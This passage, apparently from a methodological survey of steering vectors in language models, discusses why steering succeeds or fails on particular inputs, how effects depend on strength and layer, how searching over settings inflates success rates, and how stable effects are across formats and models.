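One such feature was the answer format. The matching answer was option A half the time and option B the other half, both when Tan and colleagues built the vectors and when they tested them. Steering still worked better towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter depended on the dataset. A similar bias appeared where the answers were "Yes" and "No". Such a bias can reverse the effect of steering on some questions. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the behaviour and 2 in favour of option B. The total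 shift towards the behaviour is then +3 when B is the matching answer and 1 − 2 = −1 when A is. The average shift is still +1, but steering makes the behaviour less likely on the half of the questions where A is the matching answer.

In some datasets, these biases accounted for much of the variation between questions, but in others they left most of it unexplained. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, so these differences between behaviours are not entirely specific to one model. Tan and colleagues suggested that a behaviour that is hard to steer may not correspond to a single direction, or may be several behaviours that the model represents separately.

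### What the training activations predict

Braun and colleagues followed up that suggestion on 36 of these datasets. They tested whether two measures of the activations used to build a vector predict how reliable it will be.

The first, directional agreement, is the mean cosine similarity between the vector and the difference from each pair of training examples. In the earlier three-number example, the differences (3, 0, −2) and (1, −2, 2) have similarities of about 0.74 and 0.60 with their average. If there were hundreds of differences pointing in unrelated directions, the similarities would be much closer to zero.

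The other measure, called the discriminability index or d′, concerns separation. It places every training activation on the line through the positive and negative means and computes

d′ = distance between the two means / typical spread around each mean

If both groups follow a bell curve, about 2% of activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint at a d′ of 4, compared with about 31% at a d′ of 1.

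Both measures predicted larger average shifts and fewer reversals. In the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the logit difference by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, depending on the style of the training prompts, and 10% to 23% of questions moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable datasets, about half of the questions moved the wrong way. An intuitive explanation is that steering adds the same vector to every input, so it can only work consistently if roughly the same change turns a non-matching activation into a matching one each time.

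Braun's thesis reports that the lengths of the individual differences, relative to their average length, were distributed similarly in good and bad datasets, so uneven lengths are probably not the problem. Cancellation is a more likely cause. In the most steerable datasets, a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, but in the least steerable it was more than four times as long, because the differences largely cancelled out when averaged.

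The thesis also compared seven styles of training prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but none was clearly more reliable than the others. Prompts with instructions and no supplied answer gave vectors that stabilized after as few as ten pairs, but those vectors were not much better than the rest, so a direction can be estimated precisely and still not work very well.

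More surprisingly, the different vectors often failed on different questions. Datasets that were hard for one style were generally hard for the others, but success on individual questions was only loosely correlated across styles, and for some pairs the correlation was negative. Whether steering fails therefore depends on both the question and the vector, so testing a single vector is not enough to sort questions into steerable and unsteerable ones.

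These correlations come from one model answering multiple-choice questions, and Braun acknowledges that they don't prove a causal mechanism. Good agreement and good steering may both result from the model having a single coherent direction for the behaviour.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) seems to contradict the finding about separation, but it is weak evidence against d′. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found essentially no correlation between the separation of positive and negative examples and the resulting trait score (r = −0.045). They measured separation as the raw difference between the examples, whereas d′ divides that difference by the spread. They also scored the steered text itself rather than its change from unsteered text, so a model that is already agreeable could score highly on agreeableness even with a useless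 vector.

Bas and Novak compared steering a model with asking it to play a part, across several types of behaviour. On a scale of 0 to 100, steering towards personality traits scored 90.8 and asking scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and asking scored 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition but is less effective at supplying knowledge. That is plausible, but steering also made the text much less coherent and relevant in general, which may explain some of the low scores.

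In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to distinguish reasons for failure. He applied the network's final output step directly to an activation from a middle or late layer and checked whether the correct answer ranked first. Across 24 matched families of two-answer concepts, the best score at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77 in one model, but for concepts such as odd and even numbers, the change was typically below 0.01.

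Billa also trained a small network to recover the answer from the same activations, and it sometimes succeeded where the direct reading failed. In such a layer, the information is present but not in a form the output step can use. Billa argues that steering with a difference of means will then fail, though another method might work. If the small network also fails, he takes the concept to be absent at that layer. The prediction covers only single-token answers, and across five families with different task formats, the correlation was 0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

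### When a vector favours the likelier answer

A steering vector may also fail because it tracks something other than the concept it is named after. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that this is common for vectors meant to represent correctness, safety or bias. They hypothesize that these vectors mostly track how likely the model is to give a particular answer, which is the total probability of all the texts that express that answer. They call this set of texts the answer's basin.

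To test it, they built vectors from right answers minus wrong answers on two datasets, one about social bias (BBQ) and one about safety (SafetyBench), and added them to the activations of Gemma 3 4B. They compared questions on which the model had initially favoured the right answer with questions on which it had favoured the wrong one, using 100 of each for BBQ and 300 of each for SafetyBench. Steering with the same vector at the same strength favoured whichever answer had been more likely before steering.

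A steering vector can easily look unreliable when it has a consistent effect that the experimenter has misidentified. Suppose a model favours the right answer on 70% of questions, and a vector strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. The vector will help the right answer on 70% of questions and hurt it on the other 30%. An experimenter who looks only at the totals will report a correctness vector that works most of the time, although the vector carries no information about correctness.

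Yu and colleagues built the vectors only from questions on which the model already favoured the right answer. Correctness and likelihood under the model therefore coincided in every training example, so subtracting the means could not have separated them. The result shows what such training data can produce, but it doesn't rule out a separate direction for correctness.

They also report broader evidence. When they built vectors from questions on which the model favoured the wrong answer, still subtracting wrong from right, the vectors pointed roughly the opposite way. If the vectors mainly represented correctness, both kinds should have pointed the same way. But this comparison used a two-dimensional projection, and the vectors may have agreed in the many dimensions it left out. The steering test also covered only one model, and it measured which answer gained more, so the model's final answer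 may not have changed.

### Predictable and unpredictable failures

If researchers can predict which inputs will fail, they can include the failures in the finding. For example, they can replace "the vector works on half the questions" with "the vector works when option B is the matching answer". How the failures affect the four claims depends on the condition. Failures caused by a low starting probability do not weaken the claims, since the push may be the same on every input. Failures that vary with the answer letter, or with the answer the model initially favoured, cast doubt on claim 2, because the effect seems to depend on something other than the named content. Failures that occur where the concept has no usable representation show researchers where to look for the components in claim 4.

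One can test a predictor by intervening on it. For example, to check whether the answer letter matters, one can swap the two options on the same question and see whether the effect reverses. This gives much better evidence than a correlation across questions.

However, predicting when steering will fail doesn't always explain why it fails. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* trained a classifier to predict from the first few generated tokens whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. Its F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, was about 0.8 for familiar concepts and 0.72 for new ones. But the classifier used activations recorded after steering had begun, so it may partly be detecting that steering is already working. The outcome can evidently be predicted early, which can save computation but doesn't explain why one input responds and another doesn't.

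Hundia and colleagues tested an even simpler signal of the outcome in three newer models. After a model had answered, they checked whether the activation of its answer lay on the positive or negative side of the line used for d′. In multiple-choice tests, the side matched the actual outcome almost perfectly for three behaviours with a d′ of roughly 5 to 10, but hardly better than chance for two with a d′ of about 2. In free text, the results were inconsistent. Because this method needs the model's answer, it can only check the output after the fact.

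If nothing predicts which inputs fail, the randomness of sampling may be responsible, and repeating the same input will show whether it is. For a given input, vector and strength, the network computes the same probabilities on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. If an input fails every time, the failure is therefore not due to chance and has a cause somewhere in the activations, even if nobody has found it.

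Such failures do not contradict claim 1, but they make the success rate a poor predictor of success on new inputs, where the unknown factor may be more or less common. They also weaken any argument for claim 4 based only on successful trials. Suppose someone identifies an attention head that is active whenever a model names an injected concept. If the head is just as active when the model fails to name the concept, something elsewhere in the network must determine whether the model succeeds.

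## What dependence on strength and layer shows

When steering fails on an input, an experimenter can try other strengths or layers. Testing many settings gives a curve or a grid of results instead of one success rate. This is closer to what White and Garcez wanted, an account of how the outcome varies over a range of values of the cause. But ordinary features of neural networks can produce a striking curve without any special mechanism, and anyone who tries enough settings will find a good one by luck.

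### Three response curves

As α increases, the success rate may rise steadily, stay near zero and then jump, or rise and then fall.

A steady rise in the effect as more of the vector is added suggests that the network represents the concept as a matter of degree, but averaging many abrupt responses can also produce a smooth curve. If 100 prompts each switch abruptly from failure to success, at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, the success rate rises in a straight line. Plotting each prompt separately would show the abrupt switches.

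A jump may come from a detector in the network that responds only when the concept is strong enough, but a steady push on the log-odds can also produce one, as in the earlier example of prompts that start at 1% and 30%. If the log-odds rise in a straight line through the jump, the threshold comes from how the software picks the answer. A sudden bend in the log-odds would be better evidence of a threshold inside the network.

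A rise followed by a fall is the hardest shape to interpret. A mechanism that operates over a certain range of inputs and fails beyond it could produce this shape, but theory also predicts it in networks that have no such mechanism.

### What the theory of steering strength predicts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived their results for a simplified model that has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Each concept is a set of tokens, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and steering acts directly on the activation that the output matrix reads. In this model, steering with a difference of means changes the probability of a token z as follows:

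steered probability of z ∝ (unsteered probability of z) × e^(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. It is high for tokens that are much more common when the concept is present.

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering moves more probability to tokens with a high M, which raises the average. The average eventually exceeds the M of most tokens, and those tokens then lose probability. Only the tokens with the highest M gain at every strength.

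Suppose a model can continue a sentence with "the", "happy" or "ecstatic", and that M is 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The formula gives these probabilities:

| α | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 2.25 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

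An experimenter who measures only "happy" will find that steering works best at a strength of 2.25 and then stops working, while one who counts both joyful words will find that more steering always helps. "Happy" falls only because the vector promotes the other joyful word even more, so explaining its rise and fall doesn't require a component that detects joy or becomes overloaded.

The theory also predicts that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it, and that the probability of the whole concept follows an S-shaped curve. To test the second prediction, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model judge whether each completion contained the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped. In some of the exceptions, a punctuation mark had become the most likely token and the text degenerated.

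Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which the theory expresses as a rise in cross-entropy. Near α = 0 this rise grows with α², so doubling a small α roughly quadruples it. There is no term proportional to α because training has already brought the cross-entropy to a minimum, where small changes in any direction have almost no effect. On a million tokens of web text, the measured cross-entropy followed this U shape around α = 0 in every model tested.

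Real transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before computing the logits, a step that the simplified model leaves out and that matters at very large α. When αv is much larger than everything else in the activation, rescaling leaves almost nothing of the prompt, and the output depends only on which tokens the vector itself points towards. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for a joy vector and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for a mathematics vector. Getting the right word at such a strength is therefore very weak evidence that any component processed the concept, because the vector may have acted on the logits directly.

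### Why the working range is narrow

Another explanation for the fall at high strengths is that the later layers learned to handle only the activations that occurred in training. A large enough αv moves the activation away from those, and the output degrades.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this account by measuring preference and utility separately. Each prompt has two matched answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio between their probabilities. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either answer, a proxy for its ability to produce any sensible answer.

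The distinction matters because a success rate combines both. Suppose a model gives the joyful answer with probability 0.02 and the gloomy one with probability 0.06, and strong steering changes these to 0.006 and 0.002. The model used to prefer the gloomy answer by three to one and now prefers the joyful one by the same ratio. But the joyful answer is also less than a third as likely as before, because the model produces other text more often. An experimenter who counts only joyful answers will therefore conclude that steering backfired.

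In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference first changed in a straight line as the strength increased, then bent and flattened out. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. To explain this, Xu and colleagues multiply the effect of the vector by a factor D that decreases with distance from ordinary activations:

preference = (aα + b) × D(α) + c

The fitted curves had an R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 is a perfect fit). This supports the account less than it seems to, because D alone has three adjustable numbers on each side of zero and can fit many smooth curves. The fit also doesn't measure how far any activation is from ordinary ones. The rescaling step would also flatten the preference curve, since it makes every logit approach a fixed value as α grows.

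*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reason to expect strong steering to move activations out of the region they ordinarily occupy. If ordinary activations lie on a curved surface, a straight step tangent to the surface eventually leaves it, and the distance from the surface at first grows with the square of the step's length. On a circle of radius 10, a tangent step of length 1 ends 0.05 outside the circle, and one of length 5 ends 1.2 outside.

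They estimated the curvature by dividing the length of the shortest path between two activations along a learned surface by the straight-line distance. This ratio, which would be 1 on a flat surface, was often well above 1 and differed between concepts. By design, their method lengthens paths through regions where the estimate of the surface is uncertain, so some of the excess may reflect uncertainty instead of curvature. Still, steering along a curved path worked better than along a straight one in the two small models they tested, as one would expect if the curvature is real.

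None of this requires a mechanism dedicated to the concept. The vector only has to be strong enough to make the target answer more likely than the model's original one, and weak enough to keep the text coherent. If a prompt needs a shift of 4 in the log-odds, the vector supplies 2 per unit of α, and text becomes incoherent at α = 3, then the working range runs from 2 to 3. A vector that supplied only 1 per unit would need α = 4, by which point the text is already incoherent, so it would have no working range. A narrow range shows that the effect is small relative to the damage, but not how the network produces the effect.

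Measuring preference and utility at every strength helps to show why the success rate falls. If preference is still rising when the success rate falls, general damage explains the fall. If preference falls while the model remains competent at everything else, the network's response to this content depends on the content's strength, and it makes sense to look for a component responsible.

A scoring rule can also create a peak. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, injected concepts into models that process both images and text. They asked each model what it saw and, separately, whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept as a thought and did not also report seeing it. In Gemma-3-27B, the success rate was highest at a strength of 0.2, measured as a fraction of the activation's length. But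 the share of trials in which the model reported seeing the concept rose from 0% at 0.1 to 23% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. Above 0.2, the concept still strongly influenced the answers, but increasingly in a form that the rule counted as failure. At 0.4 and above, injections could also disrupt the answer format, which counted as failure too.

### Where content is carried and where it is used

Varying the layer raises a different problem, because a layer can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. In an extreme case that Billa found in Gemma 2 2B, a trained classifier could identify the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect.

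Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, directly compared reading and steering emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, classifiers trained on activations from sound or images were best at recognising emotions in text at layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers (numbered from 0). Steering towards joy at that layer raised the probability of joy in the generated text, as rated by a separate classifier, by only 0.02, the same as a random vector. Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55.

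Wang and colleagues get this 26-fold gap by comparing four injections with one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. With only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the layer 18 effect just includes zero and overlaps the interval for layer 27. A weak effect at the last layer is also unsurprising, because no later layers can respond to the vector.

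The comparison across models is better evidence that the best layer for reading can differ from the best layer for steering. In all three models, the best layer for steering was between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best layer for reading ranged from 29% to 100%. Wang and colleagues call the steering range an architectural invariant, which is a strong claim to make from three models.

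An effect can also start and then disappear if later layers cancel the added vector. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports an apparent case. Steering at a single layer changed what classifiers could read at that layer, but the change faded within a few layers and never affected the model's behaviour. Steering a range of layers produced a change that persisted to the output. The suggested explanation is that the model corrects isolated disturbances. If so, a layer can seem to have no effect when layers are steered one at a time, even though its activations carry the concept and the vector is accurate.

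### Extracting and injecting at the same layer

Most layer sweeps, including those of Billa and of Wang and colleagues, build a new vector from the activations at each layer and inject it at that same layer, so the vector and the injection site change together. Steering might work better at layer 20 than at layer 10 because the activations at layer 20 give a better vector, or because the layers after 20 respond more strongly to the same content.

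An experimenter can separate these explanations by crossing the layers. Suppose the ordinary sweep gives success rates of 5% at layer 10 and 40% at layer 20. The two explanations predict different results for the crossed conditions:

| Vector built at | Injected at | If only the vector's quality matters | If only the injection site matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | Layer 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Layer 20 | Layer 20 | 40% | 40% |
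| Layer 20 | Layer 10 | 40% | 5% |
| Layer 10 | Layer 20 | 5% | 40% |

In the crossed conditions, vectors injected at the same site need the same dose, or differences in their lengths will confuse the comparison. Even then, failure in a crossed condition is harder to interpret than success, because the network may represent the same concept by different directions at the two layers. A vector from one layer would then mean something else at the other.

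### Equal strengths are not equal doses

Even an ordinary sweep can compare layers unfairly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the concept vectors of Gemma-3-27B are about twenty times longer at layer 41 than at layer 21, so using α = 1 at both layers adds a much longer vector at layer 41. The sweep might show an effect at one layer and none at the other only because the added vector was too short at layer 21 or too long at layer 41.

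Their solution was to scale the vector to the activation:

h′ = h + α × (length of h) × (v / length of v)

With this rule, α = 0.2 always adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of scaling. This scaling makes the size of the disturbance comparable between layers, but its effect can still depend on the layer. When Billa added tiny random vectors while Gemma 2 2B processed arithmetic prompts, a vector added at layer 18 changed the logits about two and a half times as much as one of the same length added at layer 24.

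No choice of units will make every layer respond equally, so it is better to report results for every combination of layer and strength. Another option is to compare layers at strengths that do equal damage on unrelated prompts. A layer is better by this standard if it gives more of the intended effect.

### Predicting which layers and concepts will work

Billa proposed a way to choose the layer before steering. His Linear Accessibility Profile scores each layer by how often the direct reading described earlier gives the right answer. Besides predicting which concepts respond to steering, the score predicted which layers work best for a given concept, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92.

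Some of this correlation comes from depth, because both the score and the steering effect tend to increase towards the end of the network. After controlling for depth, the correlation was 0.51 across five families of concepts in Gemma 2 2B. In four of the five, steering at the layer with the highest score achieved at least 99.7% of the best effect at any layer. In the fifth, geography, the score was highest at layer 25, but the best layer was 22, and steering at layer 25 had almost no effect.

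The correlation across concepts reported earlier is also partly due to easy cases, where the score and the effect are both near zero. Without these cases, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in three others.

Billa steered Gemma 2 2B from London towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in the heart of Paris, whereas steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. This is useful for controlling a model but is weak evidence about mechanisms. According to Billa, the score works because the vector has to point towards the target word when it reaches the output step. A vector that points that way near the end of the network can raise the word's logit almost directly, so successful steering doesn't show that any later component recognised the concept.

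This may also explain why Billa's best layers were much later than those of Wang and colleagues. Billa measured single-word answers, which a vector can favour directly, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the emotional tone of whole passages, which probably depends on further processing in later layers.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that many apparent failures of steering are failures to find the right layer and strength. For each concept, they ran a search of 50 trials spread over every layer and nine strengths. Many neighbouring settings worked well for some concepts, but for others small changes in layer or strength ruined the result. The best layer also differed between concepts.

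When a study steers every behaviour at the same layer and strength, a vector can look weak only because the setting was badly chosen. Braun and colleagues steered at layer 13 throughout, so some of their least steerable behaviours might have responded better at another layer.

Robertson and colleagues also narrowed the search in advance to the 15 layers where the differences between positive and negative examples, measured at the last token of the prompt, agreed best in direction. This cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by about 40% on average. Their case for searching is convincing, but the best score in a search is the maximum of many noisy measurements, so it will tend to be too high.

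### Why the best layer need not contain the mechanism

The layer where an intervention works best may not be where the mechanism sits. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gave an early reason for doubt. ROME, an existing method, could change a fact in a language model by altering the weights of one MLP. Its inventors had chosen the layer with the help of causal tracing, a form of patching. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "the Space Needle", so that the model no longer produces the right city, then restores the original activations at a few layers to see which of them can bring the answer back.

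If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the editing method's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

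The test was less decisive than these percentages make it seem. Edits achieved an average score above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. And if an experimenter can change a fact by editing almost any layer, success at one layer is poor evidence that the model stores the fact there.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing tasks, including one designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing results somewhat predicted success on that task, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. The peak of a layer sweep shows where an experimenter can best change the output, which is not necessarily where the network carries the information. To support claim 4, researchers would need to show that particular components at or after that layer carry the influence.

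### The cost of searching

Suppose steering has a 10% chance of success at each of 40 combinations of layer and strength, and an experimenter runs 50 trials of each. The combinations will average five successes, but the best will show about ten. An experimenter who reports the best result will therefore give a success rate of about 20%, twice the true rate.

The grid will also appear to have a best layer, although the layers are all the same. An ordinary confidence interval does not prevent this error, because it is valid only if the experimenter chose the setting before seeing the results. For ten successes in 50 trials, the standard 95% interval runs from just above 10% to 34%, which narrowly excludes the true rate.

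The Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence from each setting. It keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% by dividing 5% by the number of settings, which gives 0.125% for each of the 40. The best setting would then need at least 13 successes in 50, or 26%, to count as better than 10%. This is stricter than necessary when the settings share prompts, because their errors are likely to be similar and the best result less inflated.

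A simpler method is a held-out test, in which the experimenter uses some trials to pick the setting and new ones to measure its success rate. In the example, the rate would fall back to about 10%. If the claim is meant to cover new concepts or prompts, the new trials should use them, because the setting may have looked good only because of something peculiar to the old ones.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues followed this procedure. They compared seven layers at five strengths using 50 concepts, and the best combination had a success rate of 38%. On 100 other concepts, that combination's rate was 33%. The five-point drop could be due to chance with samples of this size, but 33% is the figure to quote. The one-in-five rate in the experiment on injected thoughts also comes from the best layer and strength, so it may somewhat overestimate the rate on new trials.

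Experimenters can avoid the search by fixing the layer and strength before seeing any outcomes. They can take the setting from earlier studies or choose the layer with Billa's profile, which uses only unsteered activations. But if the effect is weak, they can't tell whether the vector or the setting was at fault, as Robertson and colleagues point out. Searching on one set of trials and testing on another avoids both problems but requires more trials.

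### Checking results while an experiment runs

Another kind of selection occurs when experimenters check results as they come in and stop once the results look favorable. If an intervention does nothing, checking ten times at even intervals with a standard 5% test raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a solution from statistics to interpretability. For a score between 0 and 1, such as a success rate, a simple 95% interval after n trials extends in each direction by

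√(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n)

This margin of error is 19 percentage points after 50 trials and about 4 after 1,000, but it is valid only if the experimenter fixed the number of trials in advance. Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals for which there is a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value. The experimenter can then check the results after every trial and stop at any time.

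The simplest version leaves 35 points of uncertainty after 50 trials and more than 9 after 1,000. A more refined version narrows faster when the scores vary little. Asiaee used both to test a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The refined version needed 102 samples to show that patching these heads restores at least 90% of the original behaviour on average, while the simple one needed 1,875.

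Asiaee also requires the experimenter to state which inputs and interventions the average covers. In one test, he measured how well a compressed version of an image classifier matched the original when he swapped some internal values for those from another image. The estimated match was 98% when he swapped each value with probability 0.1 and 56% with probability 0.5. Each number describes a different range of interventions, so neither is the compressed network's true score. A steering success rate depends on the chosen strengths in the same way.

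As Asiaee acknowledges, these methods make an estimate reliable without showing that it measures the right thing.

### Comparison with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently meaningful activity, because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. Several of its methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights.

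They propose applying the same method to the trained network and to a number of random ones with the same architecture. If B random networks give scores, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Classifiers that read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing at every layer. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on networks with random weights, probably because random layers still pass on information about the words in the review. When the classifiers had to identify parts of speech instead, only the middle layers of the trained network were distinguishable from the random networks.

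The test used only 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer could pass only by beating all 20, and no result could have remained significant after correcting for the 12 layers tested, because that would require at least 239 random networks. Finding no difference for sentiment is therefore weak evidence that there is none, especially since the later layers showed a clear upward trend compared with the random networks.

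For steering, a random network is often too easy to beat. It produces gibberish, so it will almost never name an injected concept, however careless the experiment. Méloux and colleagues themselves call correcting such artefacts "a very low bar". They also mention shuffling the labels, which suits steering better. The experimenter randomly reassigns the prompts to the positive and negative sets, builds new vectors, repeats the entire search and records the best result. Many repetitions show how good the best setting would look if the vectors had nothing to do with the concept. This method also accounts for the number of settings and any similarity between them, because every shuffled vector goes through the same search.

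With 40 settings and 50 trials each, repeating the search for 200 shuffles would take 400,000 trials, whereas a held-out test of the best setting might take a hundred. The held-out test is enough to correct an inflated success rate, while the shuffled searches show whether vectors without the concept could have done as well.

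## Whether the effect survives a change of conditions

An effect that recurs on new, held-out trials of the same kind can still disappear when researchers ask the same questions in French, offer multiple-choice answers, or switch to another model. How much this matters depends on what changed and what the researchers claimed.

### Invariance

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, explains invariance with a spring. Within a certain range, the spring pulls back with a force proportional to its extension:

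F = −kX

where X is the extension and k is the stiffness. This relation can break down in three ways:

- **New settings of the cause.** If someone stretches the spring too far, the force stops rising in proportion, and the spring may snap.
- **New background conditions.** Extreme heat can also break the relation, although temperature does not appear in the equation.
- **Another object.** A spring of a different kind may never have obeyed the equation.

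We can check whether a steering effect holds at higher values of the strength α, in the same model with a different prompt format, and in another model.

Woodward treats invariance as a matter of degree above a threshold. A relation meets the threshold if it holds under at least some interventions on the cause. The link between barometer readings and storms does not meet it, however widespread that link is. The equation relating a spring's extension to its force does, even if only a few springs obey it and only for small extensions. Within that range, the extension explains the force. Woodward grants that this explanation is shallow, and that a deeper one would rest on generalisations that hold under a wider range of interventions.

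A causal relation is also less useful if it holds only under a narrow range of conditions. The Brains Blog's *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* compares shooting someone through the heart with dropping a sheet of paper from a tall building. The shot would kill in almost any weather, but the paper would have landed elsewhere if the wind had been slightly different. Both relations are causal, but only the first helps much in predicting what will happen next time.

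### Breadth and guidance

Philosophers often call invariance under new background conditions "stability". *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) identifies two ways to make a causal claim more stable.

A causal claim has more breadth if it holds in more circumstances. Suppose a gene makes people take risks. "The gene causes risk-taking" is true of many more carriers than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", which is true only of those who can afford it and live near a suitable bridge. A causal claim gives more guidance if it states the circumstances that the relation requires. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" fails for people whose cholesterol is the harmless high-density type. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" covers the same patients but excludes the cases where the original claim fails.

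If a vector works in English but fails in French, a researcher can look for a description of the effect that holds in both languages, or she can limit the claim to English prompts. Limiting the claim makes it accurate, though the vector still fails in French.

Blanchard and colleagues also note that two relations can be equally strong on average but differ in stability. For example, one vector might raise the probability of an honest answer by 0.2 in each of four formats, while another raises it by 0.8 in one format and not at all in the other three. Both have an average effect of 0.2, but the first is more likely to work in a fifth format.

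### A test for steering

A test of stability changes one condition at a time and keeps the rest as they were:

| Condition to vary | Example | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase the question | Meaning, format, language, model |
| Format | Replace an open question with multiple choice | Question, correct answer, language, model |
| Language | Translate the prompt into French | Question, format, model |
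| Model | Replace Llama with Qwen | Prompts and the method of building the vector |

In the first three rows, the vector, layer, strength and steered tokens should also stay the same. If the researcher builds a new vector from French prompts, she is testing whether her method works in French, not whether the English vector does. Both are worth testing, but she should report which one she tested. A vector usually can't be reused in a different model, because the two models' activations have different lengths and no common coordinates, so she has to build a new vector or translate the old one.

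The new condition also needs its own unsteered baseline. A vector can barely increase the rate of an answer that the model already gives 99% of the time, and it may have little effect if the model can't do the task in that format.

Steering vectors have to be tested for their effects, even when vectors from different datasets point in similar directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used several datasets to build vectors meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from different datasets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour. The similarity may only mean that the vectors captured the same useless feature from each dataset.

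To show how widely an effect holds, a researcher can list every condition she tried, including the failures, with the effect and its uncertainty in each. Her claim should then name the conditions in which the effect held. Success in three prompt formats is only modest evidence about a fourth, however many prompts she ran in each, because three is a small sample of formats.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

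In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ran a similar test on in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it should continue with "dirty". They used seven concepts: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each appeared in three formats, which were open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They ran 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations on four models, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5.

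They scored every attention head on two properties, causal effect and abstraction. To measure causal effect, they scrambled the examples in the prompt ("house → cold, eagle → small") so that they no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. To measure abstraction, they compared a head's outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more alike when the two prompts shared a concept, whatever their format. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest causal effects, and a concept vector is the same sum for the most abstract heads.

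In all four models, none of the five heads with the largest causal effects was among the five most abstract. This alone is weak evidence that the two roles are separate, because two random sets of five would rarely overlap either. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 100 by causal effect and the top 100 by abstractness shared 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 would share about ten. This suggests that the two properties tend to occur together to some extent.

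Function vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, while the similarity between concept vectors depended mostly on whether they represented the same concept.

For the steering test, each prompt gave three examples of one concept and then two of translation from English to French. Without steering, the models tended to continue translating, and the vector had to bring them back to the earlier concept. In one prompt for Llama 3.1 70B, the last word was "salty" and the earlier concept was antonym. Before steering, "sweet" had a probability of 2%, and the beginning of the French word for salty had 49%. The table shows which tokens gained most, in percentage points:

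| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
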